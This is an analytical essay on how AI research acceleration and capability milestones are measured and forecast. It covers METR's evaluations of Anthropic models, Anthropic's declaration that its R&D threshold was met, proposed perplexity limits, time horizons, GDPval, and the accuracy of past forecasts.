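When a model beats a person on a research task, the result is evidence about that task, that person and the test conditions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, whose results a program can check. Research staff also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and evaluators have much less evidence about how well models do that.

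The evidence they do have is less favorable to the models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best evaluation designs had still improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can be acceptable without being one METR would want to use.

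OpenAI also finds that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In Hong's tests, even the leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. These results are more direct evidence against full replacement than any win rate could be for it, because a model fails Anthropic's first condition if there is even one essential kind of work it can't do.

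METR's tests before each Claude release show how quickly checkable tasks are running out. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. But it saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on a more open-ended task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

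For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This information gave METR a wider view than 38 tasks could, but it made the evaluation depend more on the model's developer.

Later that month, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR based this judgment mostly on information from Anthropic and on one test, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

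In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR explained that it had asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, not whether the company was complying with its policy, so none of this tested Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic's own assessments also involve a lot of judgment. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold had become harder and more subjective than it would like. It relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the evidence in May and found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for a large acceleration before full automation. It still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very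 low.

In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was well below its own researchers and engineers in ability. The policy's first condition concerns the whole job, so that assessment may be right even if the model beats most of those employees on most tasks that METR can set.

### Measuring a speed-up without the slower world

To measure acceleration exactly, evaluators would need a second Anthropic with the same people and computers but no AI help. They have to use substitutes instead, and each one measures something slightly different.

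The cleanest substitute is a randomized trial. In its pilot on speeding up a model-training script, METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and the Fable 5 group was 1.8 times as fast. METR counted only the hours people spent actively working, so the figure measures saved labor more than saved calendar time.

If researchers became 1.8 times as productive in all their work, Cotra's formula would imply that overall progress sped up by about 17%. But the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it covers a single task with an easily measured result. A trial that included a group without AI would match the policy's wording more closely, but it would be hard to recruit for, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to risk working without it.

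A US export-control order created a rougher, unplanned test when it cut off access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. Most developers who had used the model in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Opus 4.8 until July 1. Yining Hua of Harvard studied this period, and Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that the share of work that projects accepted barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase in accepted work, while adopting a coding agent for the first time made a much larger difference.

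Hua's result doesn't contradict the pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, the blackout lasted only about two and a half weeks, the amount of accepted work also depends on how fast people review it, and the developers were not a sample of AI researchers. Hua's result does show why a speed-up on one task may overstate the gain to a whole project, because faster coding can leave work waiting for approval.

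METR's most ambitious attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), uses the company's past progress as the substitute. A small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index works much like a Bradley–Terry fit with benchmarks as the opponents. It assigns each model a strength and each benchmark a difficulty, and uses the difference to predict the model's score.

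Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

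Like Elo ratings, the index has an arbitrary zero, but this doesn't affect the rate of growth. The size of a point cancels out when METR divides one rate by another. Interpreting the ratio still requires assuming that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down, which benchmark scores can't guarantee. The index also provides little information about work without clear answers.

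METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the recent speed-up is smaller than it looks, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation much less plausible.

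Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment or rely on an index that METR considered less informative.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) names reinforcement learning as one such factor, because for a time it let the same research effort produce larger gains.

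Whether Anthropic has already crossed its threshold could depend on the 80% figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and a fifth of the increase has causes other than AI, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the same share of the increase had other causes, the measured ratio would have to be about 2.7 for AI alone to double the pace of progress.

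Cotra reads the policy less strictly, as requiring twice the fastest earlier rate and a plausible link to automation. On that reading, METR's findings suggest that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as Cotra concluded. Cotra's reading fits the wording at least as well as the stricter one, because Anthropic asks only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. But the policy also mentions the rate Anthropic would *expect* without significant AI help, and that rate should include any gains that would have happened anyway. Under either reading, if AI was already helping with research by 2025, the earlier rate is too high a baseline and the ratio understates AI's contribution.

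### Why Anthropic cited an expected doubling

Anthropic's statements changed over three months, although the underlying numbers changed very little. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. A private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

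The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a pass mark makes it look decisive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

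In early November, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

Anthropic's policy allows it to rely on a forecast, and the uncertainty in the measurements gives the company a reason to do so. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a somewhat less than even chance that the observed ratio is above 2. If the pace is still rising, a forecast can reach 2 sooner and with more confidence than a measurement of the past year. Using a forecast also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without claiming that any particular model had met it. The company had just decided not to treat Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold, and Mowshowitz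 objected to that decision, citing METR's estimate.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for a safety threshold because the precautions take time. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, and regular checks for dangerous goals in its models. A company that waited for several generations of data might start this work after the danger had arrived. But outsiders can't check an expectation, especially when the evidence behind it is confidential. Anthropic could have made its claim easier to assess by publishing the forecast and the results that would show it to be wrong.

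### Limits for models that are better than people

Once models beat people at most tasks that evaluators can check, "better than an expert" no longer separates a model that needs new safeguards from one that doesn't. A threshold can still refer to people's work at a fixed date, as OpenAI's does, or to a rate of progress. It can also use an absolute measure that keeps changing after models pass the best people.

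OpenAI has proposed such a measure. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text:

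*perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower perplexity.

Perplexity has advantages for setting thresholds. It needs no graders, rubric or human opponent, so flattery and formatting can't influence it, and it can keep falling long after models win every comparison with people. But it doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability in general. Language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at research. Evaluators would have to test what models can do at each level of perplexity before choosing a threshold.

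Small changes in perplexity can also represent large improvements. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can predict it perfectly. If the lowest possible perplexity on some text is 5, a model that goes from 5.2 to 5.1 improves its score by only 2% but removes half of its avoidable error. Companies would also have to use the same secret text and the same units, since a model that splits text into longer pieces usually has a higher perplexity even if it predicts equally well.

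Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models at the checkable research tasks on which they already match or beat people. The limit would restrict improvements in text prediction and give companies a reason to rely on reinforcement learning instead.

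This is a good argument against using perplexity alone, but companies can also tune models to the benchmarks in Anthropic's capability index. A limit that took effect when either perplexity or performance on research tasks reached a set level would be harder to get around. It would require research tasks that are still difficult for the best models, and METR had already run short of those in June.

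## How the choice of measure moves a forecast

Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met partly because of what it expected from future models. Any such forecast needs a milestone, such as matching professionals or producing acceptable work nearly every time. Models can reach these two milestones years apart, so forecasters who agree about the pace of progress can still give different dates.

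### One path of improvement, several dates

Suppose the quality of human work follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model's work has the same spread, but its mean starts at −1 and rises by 1 a year. By the earlier formula, the model's win rate is Φ(mean/√2). The share of its outputs that reach a pass mark *c* is Φ(mean − *c*).

| Year | Model's mean | Win rate | Pass rate, mark of −0.5 | Pass rate, mark of −2.5 |
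|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 24% | 31% | 93% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 69% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 76% | 93% | 99.98% |
| 3 | 2 | 92% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 98% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The model reaches parity after one year. With a pass mark of −0.5, 90% of its outputs pass after about 1.8 years and 99% after about 2.8, so a hospital that needs 99% waits nearly two years beyond parity. With a pass mark of −2.5, the model meets the 90% level at the start and reaches 99% after ten months, when it still loses most comparisons with people.

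Both kinds of percentage flatten near 100% because few losses or failures are left to remove. The model improves as much in year 4 as in year 1, but its win rate rises by 6 points in year 4, compared with 26 in year 1. Someone looking at the win rate alone might think progress had almost stopped.

A straight line can therefore give a date that is too early or too late. A line through the first two pass rates for the −0.5 mark, 31% and 69%, reaches 99% a year too soon and then continues past 100%. A line through low scores gives a date that is too late. On the same path, the model would have won 0.2% of comparisons three years before the table begins and 8% one year before. A line through those two points reaches parity eleven years after the second point, but the model reaches it after two.

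Forecasters can avoid this by converting the percentages before drawing the line. In this example, √2 × Φ⁻¹(win rate) recovers the model's mean, which rises in a straight line. Log-odds, the basis of Elo ratings, work almost as well. But the conversion can't restore precision that the test has lost. An error of one percentage point either way spans less than a month of progress around a 50% win rate, but nearly eight months around 98%.

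### What followed GDPval's linear trend

When GDPval launched in September 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the scores of OpenAI's models had risen "roughly linearly". GPT-4o, from May 2024, won or tied 12.5% of its comparisons with professionals, and GPT-5, from August 2025, won or tied 38.8%. A line through those two results rises by about 1.75 percentage points a month. It predicts 46% for December 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, and 53% for April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. The line doesn't reach 84.9% until October 2027.

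Extra ties and better tools account for some of the difference, but OpenAI's share of clear wins still rose by 3.6 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, about twice the slope of the line. Other companies' models improved quickly too. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.6% in December, up from 47.6% for Opus 4.1 at GDPval's launch.

The forecast failed mainly because progress sped up, and using a curve instead of a line would have helped very little. If the quality implied by the scores had kept rising at its old pace, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 48% and GPT-5.5 about 57%.

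The ceiling on scores matters more now. OpenAI's score rose by 32 points in the four months to December and by 14 points in the next four, so the rate of gain fell by 56%. When the scores are converted to quality, the rate fell by about 42%, though this estimate is rough because the scores include ties.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that a win rate has no "upper limit", since evaluators can replace the human baseline with ever stronger models. Replacing the baseline keeps the test useful for ranking models, but a score of 50% then no longer means parity with people. Forecasters predicting when AI will match professionals can't use the new scores unless someone links them to the old ones.

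Evaluators can also write harder tasks. Kan and colleagues, who released GDPx in November 2026, call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's leading models. The best model scores 12% on GDPx, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. But Kan and colleagues aimed for tasks that models rarely solve, and safety filters lowered some of the scores, so the 12% doesn't measure how close AI is to doing the work. A forecaster who starts from GDPx may expect a much longer wait to reach that point than one who starts from GDPval, even though the models tested on GDPx are newer.

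### Time horizons mix the two methods

METR's time horizon is a length of time, so it has no ceiling at 100%. It combines a human measure of task difficulty with absolute grading, in which a model passes or fails each task against a fixed standard.

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the calculation in three steps. Researchers record how long experts take on each task, estimate how the model's chance of success falls as that time increases, and find the length at which the chance is 50%. The usual curve is

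*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how fast success falls with length. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it matches a person over a working day, since it fails half of such tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. If the trend continues, models will reach a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months. At the seven-month doubling time METR found in its first study, that would take about a year and a half.

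Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 5.5, or almost two and a half doublings. If newer models have a similar ratio, they reach any given task length at 80% about nine months after they reach it at 50%. Extending the curve through these two points puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. The delay from 50% to 99% would then be more than two years, but this extrapolates far beyond what the data can support.

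The choice of tasks also changes the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected some old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by only about four months at the current pace. An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect grows with the length of the forecast. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing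 faster than METR reports.

Equal multiples of time may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of an hour, so some of the rapid growth between them probably came from how METR measures difficulty. Outside that range the relationship was close to METR's assumption, which is reassuring for current forecasts.

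Changing the tasks can change whether a forecast looks accurate. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but by then it was using harder tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the January forecast was right or the new tasks produce lower horizons.

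Horizons on real assignments are far shorter than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of those results with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matched the models, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

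The 50% horizon at OpenAI seems to be much longer than the 80% one. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A 50% horizon of roughly two hours would be ten times the 80% one, a wider ratio than GPT-5 had on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, so the kind of work probably matters more at OpenAI than its length.

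Naam also considers the objection that some real assignments are impossible. If 15% of assignments can't succeed however good the model is, the 50% horizon on GPT-5's curve falls by about a third, but the 80% horizon falls to less than a fifth of its former length. If more than 20% are impossible, no 80% horizon exists. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what staff can delegate without supervision, but the 33-fold gap is a poor measure of the difference in ability.

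### How the wording of a milestone changes the date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most members of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be for sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

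The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century. Without that assumption, the experts' median would move to the late 2050s.

Several parts of the definition push the date back. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the 90th-percentile professional always produces work of quality 1.28. The model's average passes that level after 2.3 years, but the model beats this professional on 90% of tasks only after 3.6 years. The word "every" adds a further delay. If occupations reach the standard at different times, with a standard deviation of one year, the last of 100 will typically be about 2.5 years behind the average. The milestone then takes about six years, compared with one year for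 parity.

A footnote to the survey instead describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In the example, passing a one-in-a-thousand professional takes 4.1 years instead of 2.3, although dropping "every" would make the date earlier. Quoting the forecast only as "AGI by 2050" omits these distinctions.

But wording can't explain the largest disagreements. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The Institute's median expert gave a 25% chance of reaching a less demanding milestone by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. The two groups expect different rates of progress. They also had different evidence, since the Institute's survey closed in May and Lifland and colleagues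 wrote just after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

Lifland and colleagues also show how much the choice of input affects the forecast for a single milestone. They forecast when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. Extrapolating models' skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic gives late 2027, and staff's estimates of how much AI increases their output give mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they fit it to METR's estimate of the current speed-up, so the forecasts span about 16 months.

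A milestone can also be too easy to be useful in forecasting. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. On the assumption that AI would beat human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Assuming only that AI would beat them on day-long tasks changed the forecasts little, because many respondents already expected that by 2027. The groups were tiny, but the result is a reason to forecast something harder than parity on short tasks.

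### How past forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
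| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

None of these forecasts used a win rate, so the table can't show whether comparisons with people are easier to predict. It does show that a forecast can be badly wrong even when the milestone is objective. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

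The misses on test scores look larger partly because percentages change fastest in the middle of the range, where a forecast that is off by a year can be off by 30 or 40 points. Measured in time, Todd's FrontierMath forecast was still more than three years too slow. Todd blames some of the error on treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%. Comparing scores by doublings works when they are low but not when they are high, since 60% can't double. Log-odds work for both, and on that scale a rise from 50% to 67% is about as large as one from 2% to 4%.

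The five misses all cover the same period, so they are closer to one surprise than to five separate pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the same kind of mistake on a much narrower question than general intelligence. The experts' median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts expected the horizon to reach 8 hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 8 hours about five months after the Mythos result.

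### Whether either measure predicts use at work

Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as an early sign of economic effects, because businesses took years or decades to adopt electricity and computers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tests part of that idea with data from business customers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April and November 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold.

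The study then compared 19 kinds of department. The share of requests going to the most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval's tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 kinds of department, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero, or no relationship. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out many of the factors behind it.

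Even a strong correlation would not show that better scores cause more use, because OpenAI may improve its models most on the work its customers already want to hand over. Growth in requests is also a weak measure of value, since people may send more requests when the answers are bad.

Adoption varies widely even when the models are the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. That fits the growth in time horizons, but the figure counts tasks requested, whether or not Codex completed them.

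Absolute quality may predict use better than win rates do, because a worker gains from trying a model when the expected time saved exceeds the time spent running it and checking the result. On GDPval, running the model and checking its work took about 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so the worker breaks even if about 28% of the outputs are good enough to use. A model can reach that rate long before it reaches parity with human workers, and GPT-5 was probably well above it while still losing most of its comparisons.

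A model can likewise rank high and still produce work that an employer won't accept. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index were among the six that Hong found below the standard for its employees. To test which measure predicts use better, OpenAI could have professionals grade GPT-5.6's GDPval outputs as usable or not. It could then compare both the usable share and the win rate with later growth in use in each department, though it would need more than 19 departments to determine which measure predicts better.
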